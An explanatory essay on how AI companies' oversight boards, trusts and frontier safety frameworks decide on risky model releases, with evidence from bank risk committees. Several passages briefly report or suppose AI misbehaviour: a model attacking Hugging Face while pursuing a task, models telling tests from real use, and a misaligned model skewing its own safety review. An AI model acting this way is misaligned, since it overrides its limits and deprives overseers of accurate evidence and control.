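# Corporate oversight boards and extreme risks from advanced AI

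## What is a corporate oversight board, and which extreme risks is it meant to reduce?

A corporate oversight board is a standing body that checks how a company handles risk. Leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies have set up several kinds, from panels of outside experts to committees of directors. The hardest question these boards face is whether to go ahead with a launch when the date is close and tests have not settled whether the new model might help someone build a weapon or act outside its instructions.

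Who decides varies from company to company. The word "board" is little help in finding out, because it covers bodies with very different powers.

### The bodies that the word covers

Shareholders own a company, a board of directors governs it and a chief executive manages it. The board sets strategic priorities, oversees risk and can replace the chief executive. It often delegates tasks such as overseeing safety to a board committee, a smaller group of directors.

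An ethics board is outside this chain of command. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes it as a collective body that is meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour but usually cannot force the directors to do anything. In a management safety group, employees or executives review the evidence on a model and advise management, or sometimes make the decision themselves. In a trust, trustees hold legal rights for a stated purpose, and an AI company can give them the right to choose some of its directors.

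| Body | Who sits on it | To whom it answers | Can it bind the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics board | Outside experts, employees or both | Whoever set it up | Usually not |
| Board of directors | Directors, many of them part-time | Shareholders, or whoever else appoints the directors | Yes |
| Board committee | Some of the directors | The full board of directors | Within the powers that the board delegates |
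| Management safety group | Employees and executives | Senior management | Only where management gives it that authority |
| Trust | Trustees | The terms of the trust | Indirectly, by choosing directors |

Meta's Oversight Board is an ethics board, but its decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram are binding. A trust can also have less power than it appears to. Anthropic's trust elects and removes the directors who fill a majority of the board's seats, but according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the company's prospectus gives it no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. Trustees who opposed a planned release would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the release could happen before they did either.

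A single decision may pass through several bodies. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of directors oversees the decision. The people closest to the evidence therefore have the least formal power, and the directors tend to receive that evidence late and as management interprets it. A body's ability to overcome these problems depends on its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision rules and resources.

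### Extreme risk, misuse and unintended harm

An extreme risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass casualties, comparable damage to society, or a lasting loss of human control over AI. Proposed thresholds for such harm vary. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) suggests tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and includes political disasters such as a war between states. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the threshold for "severe harm" at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, uses a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

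An attack that killed 500 people would meet the Frontier Governance Framework's definition but not the Preparedness Framework's. OpenAI says its other safeguards cover lesser harms, but the choice of threshold helps determine which dangers get the full procedure, and so which ones a board is likely to hear about.

Misuse is harm that a person intends and a model helps to bring about. Suppose that someone with basic technical training wants to make a known biological weapon and lacks the know-how. If a model could give that person meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, OpenAI would rate it "High" in biology and chemistry and require safeguards before release. Companies have already had to act on this kind of worry. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, report that several developers released models in 2025 with additional safeguards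 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. (The tests had not shown that a novice would succeed. They had failed to show the opposite, and the companies had to choose on that basis.)

Unintended harm occurs when a model causes harm through errors or by acting against instructions, without any person meaning to cause it. In July 2026 an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, while trying to complete a task, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The incident was far smaller than an extreme risk, but a stronger system that also pursued a task by means nobody approved could do much more damage.

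The most extreme of these risks is loss of control, which OpenAI defines as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) sees a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He wrote the statement as he joined the committee that oversees OpenAI's safety. Bengio and colleagues are more guarded about AI risks in general, writing that some have already caused documented harm, while others remain uncertain but could be severe.

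Unintended harm is also broader than misalignment, in which a model pursues goals that its developers did not want. Shevlane and colleagues deliberately leave out models that merely perform an important task badly, but a board has little reason to do the same. If an AI system that controls a nuclear power plant fails, the consequences could be devastating whether the cause was an unwanted goal or a mistake.

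The same capability can lead to both kinds of harm. A model that is very good at breaking into computers could help a criminal, and it could also break out of its own test environment. OpenAI addresses both risks in its rules for a "High" cybersecurity rating, which require safeguards against misuse before external deployment and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. Restricting who may use a model helps a good deal against criminals but does nothing to prevent an accident that starts inside the company.

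### The points at which someone can decide

A company can change course during training, testing, internal deployment, release, or use after release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) groups these into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next.

Shevlane and colleagues want developers to examine smaller or earlier models for warning signs before a large training run. If the results are worrying enough, the developer can delay the run, pause it midway or train a weaker model instead. In August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. It also kept its largest planned run on hold.

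At the testing stage, someone has to judge whether the evidence puts a model over a danger threshold. Bengio and colleagues find that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testing can miss a dangerous ability. OpenAI says it has been cautious, treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. A board can ask who made that judgement and on what grounds.

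Internal deployment begins when a company's own employees use a model for practical work, often before any public release. This is the stage a board could most easily overlook, because there is no launch to approve and no outside customer to complain. The model may still have access to tools and company systems. OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. It says its safety committee "may" oversee the company's judgements at each stage, which leaves open how many of them directors see.

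Schuett and colleagues call deployment a decisive moment. A company can release a model widely, withhold it, or restrict who can use it. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. In November 2026, the company released GPT-6 Cyber, which finds and exploits security flaws, only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The form of release also limits what anyone can do later. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can screen users and cut them off, but one that publishes the model for download gives up most of that control.

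New evidence about a model's risks can emerge after its release. Users find applications and prompting tricks that the testers missed, and the company may update the model in ways that change the risk. Somebody then has to reconsider a decision that the company regarded as settled, when customers already rely on the product.

### Why a company would set up a check on itself

Most leading developers have written down in advance how they will make these decisions. A frontier safety framework is a company's published set of rules linking a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it must have. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) traces this structure to Holden Karnofsky's "if-then commitments", which state that if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place. The level of capability that triggers these protections is called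 a capability threshold. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counts at least 12 companies that have published or announced such frameworks, and many of the measures in them are voluntary. Companies also revise their frameworks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was reworking its Preparedness Framework.

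Someone has to decide whether a model has crossed a framework's threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. Because models are expensive to develop and bring in revenue once released, executives have a financial reason to favor answers that allow a release. Schuett and colleagues warn that commercial pressure may lead companies to cut corners on safety. They cite Google's announcement, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take.

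The board of directors is the natural body to check executives who want to launch an AI system, but many directors work part-time and rely on management for their information. Those executives can therefore influence what the directors know about the launch. An ethics board, or a safety committee with its own advisers, could give the directors a second source of information.

A company may also want an oversight board to gain public trust. Outsiders cannot inspect an unreleased model, so they have little reason to believe a company's promise to behave responsibly unless someone can hold it to that promise. Giving a board the power to refuse the company's plans makes the promise more believable, because the company risks losing business opportunities. Anthropic warns investors that its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities even at the expense of near-term shareholder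 value, NDTV Profit reported.

### Ethics washing

Critics answer that a company can gain trust from a board without letting it constrain the company. This is ethics washing, the use of ethics principles, or of a body meant to uphold them, mainly as public relations. Companies have an incentive to do this because much of the reputational benefit comes when they announce the board, whether or not it ever stops anything. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* summarises a related argument by Schuett that, because pausing development is so expensive, developers have strong reasons to comply superficially with their own rules.

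A board that exists only for show may be worse than none. Schuett and colleagues point out that if other teams rely on the board's work, they may assess risks less thoroughly themselves. They also regard an additional layer of defence as generally desirable when the risks are catastrophic, even where it partly duplicates existing work. Both points seem right, and which one applies depends on whether the board does its job.

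Formal power is the easiest thing to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies and found board-level oversight of risk at only three, one of which had no designated risk committee. In most cases the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to go ahead. These scores are based on what companies wrote down, though, and a written power may go unused. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, makes the same distinction between a legal right to intervene and an actual intervention.

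Better evidence would be a decision that the board changed, such as a release delayed after a committee objected or a safeguard that management built after first resisting it. An announced pause is weaker evidence, because management may have decided on it alone. A board that has vetoed nothing is not necessarily idle. Executives may never bring proposals they expect it to refuse, so even a good committee could leave little evidence of this kind.

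Companies may also fail to keep safety commitments that become burdensome. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study which found that companies had kept their earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. That reason may well be sincere, since a company that pauses alone can fall behind competitors without making the world safer. But a board that enforces a company's rules has less to enforce when the company relaxes them.

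The public cannot see much of this evidence. Ellen Aprill, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, says it is hard to know how well such a company is governed because the law requires it to publish little. From outside, a committee that argues hard in private can look the same as one that approves whatever it receives. Christiano wants the world to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. For a board, that could mean publishing dated objections so that anyone can compare them with what the company did next.

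## Which design choices decide whether a board has power?

Outsiders can often read a board's charter, which shows what the board could do in a dispute with management, even when the board argues in private. Schuett and colleagues break the design of an ethics board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making process and resources. Most of these choices also arise for a board committee or a trust. They think no single design suits every company, so they set out the benefits and drawbacks of each option.

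### Responsibilities

A board can affect only the decisions that come before it. It might advise the directors, review releases and research publications, help assess particular risks, or check whether the company's risk management works. It might also interpret the company's ethics principles or act as a contact for whistleblowers. One board can do several of these tasks.

An ethics board that advises the directors can influence decisions that a company makes years before a launch. It might urge the company to spend more on safety research, question a partnership with a military, or warn that new investors will gradually pull the company towards profit. Schuett and colleagues think such advice works best where the ethics board can speak directly to the directors, ideally to a risk committee, and where the directors understand the risks and want to reduce them. Even a good adviser will achieve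 little if the directors care mainly about profit or prestige.

A board that reviews releases works closer to the point where harm can occur. It could set a general strategy, such as the staged release that OpenAI used for its language model GPT-2. In a staged release, the company publishes a smaller model first and larger ones only if it sees no meaningful misuse. The board could also examine each launch, much as a university's institutional review board examines experiments on people before they begin. Research papers may need the same scrutiny, because a published method can help someone cause harm even if the company releases no model. But a board whose remit starts at release would not oversee the company's internal use of its models.

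In a risk assessment, board members could point out hazards missing from the company's list, try to get past a model's safety filter themselves, or commission a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Checking all of a company's risk management takes more time and requires expertise that most ethics board members lack. It also adds little where an internal audit team already does this work.

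Even the task of interpreting a company's principles can give a board real authority. One of Google's AI principles was "be socially beneficial", and a board could rule that releasing an easily misused model would violate it. The ruling would matter only if the company took its principles seriously and had agreed to follow the board's interpretation. Frontier safety frameworks leave similar room for interpretation, since someone has to decide how much help to a novice counts as "meaningful".

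### Legal structure

An internal board is part of the company. Its members are employees, so they know whom to ask when something looks wrong, and they understand the company's norms and habits. DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee appears to be an internal board. Schuett and colleagues credit it with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins.

That closeness also makes the board vulnerable. Senior management or the directors can disband it at any time, and its members have no legal means of enforcing its decisions. An employee on the board who argues against a lucrative launch may be opposing the people who decide her next promotion. The board therefore depends on management's trust when it works with management, and on the directors' trust when it opposes management.

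An external board is a separate nonprofit or company that has a contract with the AI company. Its members have less to fear from an unwelcome decision and more freedom to put the public interest first. The contract can oblige the AI company to follow the board's decisions. One external board could also serve several AI companies and build expertise that none of them would pay for alone. But its members start with public information and whatever the company decides to share, and they take longer to learn how the company works. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept such a board, because it would reduce their own power.

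A binding decision is also weaker than it sounds. If a contract forbids a company to release a model without the board's consent, the board still cannot physically stop the company from releasing it. The worst legal consequence, according to Schuett and colleagues, is contractual liability, which in practice means that the company may have to pay. A company that expected to earn $1 billion from the model could treat a $50 million penalty as a cost of doing business. The problem is worse for extreme risks, because a payment afterward does nothing for the people the model has harmed. The size of the penalty therefore matters a great deal, as does whether the board learns of the plan before the release.

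Meta's Oversight Board shows how a company can build an external board in practice. As Schuett and colleagues described it in 2023, it consisted of two legal entities, a purpose trust (a trust that exists to serve a stated aim) and a limited liability company. The arrangement worked as follows:

1. Meta paid money into the trust, several years in advance, and appointed the trustees.
2. The trust funded the limited liability company, which the trustees managed.
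3. The trustees appointed the board's members, and a committee of existing members selected the candidates after the first round.
4. The limited liability company hired the members under contract to decide the content cases.

In 2023 this was the only ethics board that Schuett and colleagues knew to have binding powers.

The layers between Meta and the board gave members some protection from angry executives. Meta did not employ the members or pay them directly, and because the money was already in the trust, it could not cut the next month's budget after a bad month. But Meta chose the trustees and could decide whether to add more money when the trust ran out. An AI company that copied the structure would probably keep both powers.

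The powers of Meta's board would be harder to copy than its structure. Its members rule on posts, mostly after the fact, and Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed. A board that ruled on AI releases would face a few very large decisions, each made before the release and based on evidence that only the company holds. Meta gave up control over some pieces of content, but a company that let a board decide whether to launch a product would give up much more. The law may also limit how much power a company can hand to an outside body.

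A company can reduce the trade-off between access and independence. Some members of an external board could act as liaisons who sit in on research project or directors' meetings, and the board could invite engineers to explain test results. Microsoft's AETHER Committee, an internal advisory board on AI, regularly invited engineers to its working groups. Liaisons also build the relationships through which people tend to share bad news, although a member who spends years among a project's staff may come to see the project as they do.

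### Members

Whoever picks the first members influences how the board develops. The directors can appoint them, or the company can set up a formation committee, which Schuett and colleagues prefer because it is more likely to have the time and knowledge to choose well. Careless choices can end a board, as when Google cancelled its external AI council a week after announcing it, partly because two of the appointments were controversial. If the company keeps the right to appoint later members, it can change the board's direction as seats become vacant, without overruling any of its decisions.

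The rules for removing members matter for the same reason. Schuett and colleagues would require a special majority and a serious reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and would never allow removal over the substance of a decision. Fixed terms also offer some protection. Members of Meta's board served three-year terms and could renew twice, for a maximum of nine years. Renewal carries a risk, because a member who hopes for another term has a reason to please whoever grants it.

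Most of the ethics boards that Schuett and colleagues compared had between 10 and 20 members, though Google's council had 8 and Meta's board had 22. A large board can take more cases and include people with more kinds of experience. Members of a small board can agree more easily, but a single member with a conflict of interest has more influence.

Boards of either size need technical, ethical and legal knowledge, and members from varied backgrounds are more likely to spot a risk that has no precedent. Seniority helps most on a board that can only advise, because executives are more likely to respond to someone well known. But senior people are harder to recruit, junior people often do the actual work, and famous members may add little except publicity.

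Time is probably the most neglected part of this choice. None of the external boards in the comparison seemed to require full-time work. Someone who gives two hours a week has about a hundred hours a year to cover every model, policy and complaint. That may be enough to comment on principles, but it is very little for judging whether a new model could help someone make a weapon. Full-time members could do that job properly, but few qualified people are free to work full time, and the company would have to pay them well. Members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly earned six-figure sums for part-time work.

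### Decision rules

Most boards decide by voting, and the details of the voting rules can determine the outcome in a close case. For example, a hypothetical safety committee has four members and needs three votes to adopt a decision. Its members are split two to two on whether the evidence supports releasing a new model.

With the same members, evidence and votes, a two-to-two tie blocks a model's release if the company needs the committee's approval, but allows it if the company may proceed unless the committee objects. Two votes are not enough either to approve the release or to object to it.

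| Members against the release | Release needs approval | Release proceeds unless the committee objects |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | Released | Released |
| Two | Blocked | Released |
| Three or four | Blocked | Blocked |

A stricter voting rule makes it matter more whether a release needs the committee's approval or only the absence of an objection. If the committee can act only when all four members agree, one sceptic can block a release that needs approval, but one supporter can let through a release that goes ahead unless the committee objects. Schuett and colleagues warn that requiring a high majority can bias a board towards inaction. The effect on safety can go either way, because inaction stops the release in the first case and allows it in the second.

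Attendance can also affect the outcome. If one of the two sceptics misses the meeting, the vote is two to one, which is a majority of the members present but not of the whole committee. The model then passes only if the rules count those present, as they did at Meta's board. Absences can also leave the committee without a quorum, the minimum number of members for a valid vote. If the quorum is three and two members are travelling, the committee cannot decide anything, and the default applies.

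Companies can fairly object to approval rules, since two absent board members could delay a harmless update. A company could require approval only when a model comes near a capability threshold, and let routine changes go ahead unless someone objects. Whoever decides which models count as routine would then hold much of the power.

A board also has to be able to meet in time. Meta's board met once a year and could hold special meetings in emergencies. Its rules required eight weeks' notice for in-person meetings and two days' notice for remote ones, with an exception for imminent emergencies. If only the company can call a special meeting, members who learn of a danger on their own have no formal way to respond to it.

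Finally, the rules should specify whether anyone can overturn the board's decision. A contract might let the company's directors override an ethics board if they reach the same majority as the board did, which at least forces them to take a recorded position. A board without binding powers can still influence the company. Its members can publish their decision or resign in protest, as most of the ethics board at Axon, a maker of police equipment, did in 2022. Employees may threaten to leave, and shareholders can press the company. Such pressure works best where skilled staff are scarce and the company's reputation is worth protecting.

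### Resources

The budgets of ethics boards range from almost nothing to tens of millions of dollars. Meta's board had about $20 million a year. The money pays for members' time, staff who prepare the cases and outside experts, but a company that funds its board directly can use it as leverage by hinting that next year's budget depends on this year's decisions. Schuett and colleagues therefore favour indirect funding, such as Meta's advance payments to a trust. Philanthropists could also fund a board, though they would bring their own priorities.

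A board also needs information, and the company controls most of it. Managers can delay a report or hide the important page in a long document, so a board does better if it can compare several sources.

A board might bring in outside experts, for example by hiring an audit firm to examine a model or asking a university group to attack it. Schuett and colleagues point out that a company open to such an audit would probably commission it directly, so the board would pay a lot to check work that someone has already done. That seems right for a cooperative company. The right to hire experts matters more in a dispute, when board members doubt what management has told them and can't test the model themselves.

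### How the choices combine

A simple chain helps to show why a board that looks strong on paper may still remove little risk:

**share of the risk that passes through decisions the board reviews × chance that it sees the problem × chance that it acts × chance that its decision holds**

Suppose, using numbers chosen only for illustration, that half of the risk comes from decisions that the board reviews. The board notices 60% of serious problems and acts on 70% of those it notices, and its decisions hold in 80% of the cases where it acts. Because these factors multiply, the board removes only about 17% of the risk (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.168), even though none of them is below 50%.

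Now give the same board a wider remit, perhaps by adding training runs and internal deployment, so that 90% of the risk passes through its hands. It removes 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.302, or about 30%, although its members have become no wiser or braver. (This assumes that the extra work does not make them worse at spotting problems, which for a part-time board is doubtful.)

The chain also shows what a company might lose by moving a board outside. Suppose a contract raises the chance that a decision holds from 80% to 95%, but distance from the staff lowers the chance of seeing a problem from 60% to 40%. With coverage still at one half, the board now removes only about 13% of the risk, which is less than before despite its greater legal power. Better access to information could reverse this result.

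A board may also lead other teams to take less care. If that raises the original risk by 10%, the first board's net benefit falls from about 17% to about 8%. If it raises the risk by 20%, the benefit disappears. For the board with the wider remit, the benefit would disappear at an increase of about 43%, although other teams may also relax more when a board reviews nearly everything. Schuett and colleagues suggest telling those teams plainly what the board does and does not check, and giving them reasons to stay careful.

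Real cases are more complicated, partly because the factors can decrease together. Executives have the strongest reasons to present the evidence favourably and resist an objection when the launch is the one they want most. A board's record on ordinary decisions may therefore overstate its value on the most important one.

### Evidence from banking

These factors would be hard to measure at an AI company because the disasters in question have not happened. Banks offer a rough test because their executives can also profit for years from a risk that ends in a rare, very large loss. Before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, many banks had risk committees and chief risk officers, the executives in charge of risk across the whole bank.

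Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, which the Journal of Finance published in 2013, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies that held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They built an index of the strength of risk management from six facts about each bank:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
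- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance
- whether the committee met more often than average

Four of the six concern one executive's standing, and the other two concern the directors. The main outcome was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about a dozen).

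Banks that scored higher on the index before the crisis had lower tail risk during it. An increase of one standard deviation in the index was associated with tail risk about 11% lower in 2007 and 2008, and between 5% and 13% lower from 1995 to 2010, depending on the method. The reduction over the longer period is useful but not dramatic, since it would shrink an average loss of 4.7% on the worst days to between 4.1% and 4.4%.

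It is less clear that strong risk management caused the difference. A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and give its risk officer more authority. The link held when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, so a fixed culture cannot be the whole explanation. But a bank could still become more cautious after a scare, then cut its risks and strengthen its controls in the same year. Further tests suggested that such changes in caution do not explain everything, but Ellul and Yerramilli concede that the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

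Banks with high tail risk in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management than other banks in the following decade, and they did not strengthen it any faster. If AI companies behave the same way, those that most need a strong board may be the least inclined to build one, even after a bad scare.

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) links banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008 to whom their risk officer reported to. In a sample of 85 mostly large banks, those whose risk officer reported directly to the directors had returns about 24 percentage points higher than otherwise similar banks. Where the risk officer reported to the chief executive, returns were about 28 points lower. Return on equity showed the same pattern. This fits the advice to give an ethics board its own channel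 to the directors, but the result rests on only seven banks where the risk officer reported to the directors and six where the risk officer reported to the chief executive.

Across the full sample of 372 banks, neither a dedicated risk committee nor a risk officer on the executive board was significantly associated with returns. Among the 85, having a committee was associated with worse returns, and each additional meeting with better ones. By those estimates, the combined association turned positive only once a committee met six or seven times a year, while the average committee met about four times. The exact threshold deserves little weight, but the pattern is consistent with the view that the time members spend matters more than whether a committee exists.

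Banks with more independent directors, or whose directors had more experience in finance, did no better in the crisis and on some measures did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed their banks to maximise shareholders' wealth, and so to take risks that looked profitable at the time. Independence from management does not make a director cautious. An independent director of an AI company who sees her job as raising the share price could favour an early release more strongly than the chief executive does.

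The best test of cause and effect, and the most discouraging, found that neither risk committees nor chief risk officers reduced risk at American banks. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used this change as a natural experiment on 94 banks. It compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied, and banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it. One comparison gave weak evidence that risk officers increased risk.

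Bank risk fell after the law passed, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have wrongly credited the new committees with the decline. The same mistake will be easy to make when AI companies respond to an incident by adding a safety committee along with many other measures.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Ellul and Yerramilli measured how strong a bank's risk management was, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured only whether a bank had a risk committee or risk officer. A bank can satisfy the law by hiring a risk officer who has no influence. Public filings also did not show whom the new risk officers actually reported to, so the natural experiment cannot settle whether reporting lines matter.

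Banking also offers some support for the worry that a board makes other people careless. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Dobbin 2017, with Kim Pernell and Jiwook Jung) gives two reasons why many banks bought far more of the new, complex derivatives after appointing risk officers around the turn of the century. The first is that the risk officers came to see their job as raising returns for a given level of risk. The second is moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something responsible to feel freer to act less responsibly afterwards. Pernell said in an American Sociological Association press release that the appointments may have encouraged other managers to let down their guard.

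The comparison between banks and AI companies has limits. A chief risk officer is a full-time executive with staff and daily data, which few ethics boards can match. Banks also work under supervisors who can inspect them. The studies mostly measure losses to shareholders, whereas an extreme AI risk would fall largely on people who own no shares in the company. A bank's share price reflects its worst days every year, but if an AI company went years without a disaster, nobody would know whether its board had prevented one or had been lucky.

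## Who decides under a frontier safety framework?

The banking studies suggest that a risk officer's influence depends partly on whom the officer reports to. AI companies set out the equivalent reporting lines for dangerous models in their frontier safety frameworks. Typically, employees test a model and someone compares the results with a capability threshold. A team then reports on the safeguards, a management safety group gives advice and executives decide. Directors or trustees may review the decision afterwards.

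Suppose a company's tests cannot rule out that its new model would help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. At OpenAI, the Preparedness Framework of April 2025 governs what happens next. The company has a separate framework for legal purposes, but OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic's equivalent is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July. Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August.

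### Testing the model and applying the threshold

OpenAI's testers put their findings in a capabilities report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a management group of internal safety leaders from several teams. The group considers whether the model has reached one of two thresholds. OpenAI defines a "High" capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" capability as one that could open unprecedented routes. The hypothetical model would rate as High, which requires safeguards before deployment. A Critical rating would also require them during development, so the group would have grounds to intervene much earlier.

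The testers cannot stop the model, but they influence the outcome, because they will probably miss a dangerous ability if they make little effort to draw it out. The Safety Advisory Group can ask for further evaluation if it thinks they have done too little.

At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risk. Since October 2024, the company has asked for an argument about what a model can do instead of results on tests named in advance. Anthropic explained that its best tests change too often for its board of directors to approve them beforehand. That is a fair reason, but under this approach staff choose what to measure before the directors see any evidence.

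Deciding on the basis of an argument takes more judgement than deciding on the basis of a test score. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Despite this decision, the company published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

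Anthropic has since rewritten that threshold. Its models meet it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined improvement is ninefold, and a doubled pace would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in the same time. In July 2026, Anthropic added that AI tools could speed up research dramatically without crossing the threshold, as long as other factors kept overall progress steady.

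Anthropic's chief executive and a senior safety official propose changes to the company's frontier safety framework, and the board of directors approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Such a change can determine whether a model faces stricter rules, even if the model itself stays the same.

Anthropic may already have crossed this threshold. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the company's stock market filing changed from "may imminently meet" to "has met" by 10 November. Techkoll, a Swedish site that uses AI to write its articles, took the claim from another organisation, so the report may be unreliable. The claim is at least plausible, though. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier,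 according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR's researchers thought help from AI explained much of the increase.

### Safeguards and advice

Once a model has crossed a threshold, its developers have to show that the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on both the model's capabilities and its safeguards, according to the newsletter AiNews. The group can recommend that the company deploy the model, test it further or strengthen its safeguards, but it cannot require the company to do so.

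Coulton (2025) reported that OpenAI would also seek outside advice by setting up a Frontier Risk Council, in which experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners would work closely with its teams. The council resembles an ethics board with a narrow remit, since it can only advise.

Anthropic's policy relies on a Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying it out, and names no committee like the Safety Advisory Group. The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts and makes sure the work has enough resources. The officer also decides what the policy means when its wording is unclear.

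The main document this officer receives is a Risk Report, drafted by Anthropic's experts. It must cover the dangers they considered, the evidence about each model, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Other employees then look for weaknesses in the draft, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to do the same. The internal criticism goes to the executives with the report, and later to the directors and trustees, which makes it harder for a manager to suppress an objection.

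Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) builds its assessment of misalignment from eight claims, much as a safety case would. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. A reader who rejects one claim can see how much of the conclusion depends on it. Anthropic's own model, Claude, also reviewed the assessment, and the report includes that review. Claude may well catch mistakes, but a misaligned model would have a reason to leave some in. In its policy, Anthropic warns that AI systems might one day manipulate the evidence about their own safety.

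Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each release, so the hypothetical model could reach customers between two of them. If it was significantly more capable than any model whose risks Anthropic had already analysed publicly, the company would have to publish a separate analysis. For a model used internally, Anthropic has 30 days to publish after determining that the risks from misalignment or automated research are significantly greater than before. Employees could therefore work with such a model for a month or more before the public learned of the increased risks.

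Anthropic sets goals for future safeguards in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it shares with employees, directors and trustees. The goals are public, and the company grades its own progress and can change them. One goal was to find ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. A director can cite a goal when asking why work is late, but missing a goal does not oblige anyone to hold back a model.

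### The executive decision

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which makes the final decision, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes. If the group considers the safeguards too weak but the chief executive disagrees, the release goes ahead unless the directors object.

Anthropic requires its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer to decide together whether the risk assessment is adequate and what the company may do with its models. In principle, either could withhold approval.

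In practice, the officer may be in a weak position. The policy has no rule for disagreements between the officer and the chief executive, or for who appoints or dismisses the officer. A chief executive who disagreed with the officer might therefore be able to replace them. Anthropic would give up little by requiring the directors' consent before any dismissal.

A great deal of money is also at stake. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) valued the stake of each of Anthropic's seven co-founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, at more than $20 billion after its shares began trading in November. Amodei may be sincere about safety, but few people could weigh a delay without noticing its effect on a fortune of that size.

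### Review by directors and trustees

OpenAI's framework gives the board's Safety and Security Committee oversight of decisions made under it. The board of directors can reverse a decision or require a different course of action if it learns of the problem in time.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must promptly share each approved Risk Report and their decision with the board of directors and the trustees. Neither body normally has to approve the report or the decision, but the board could still intervene because it keeps its general authority over management.

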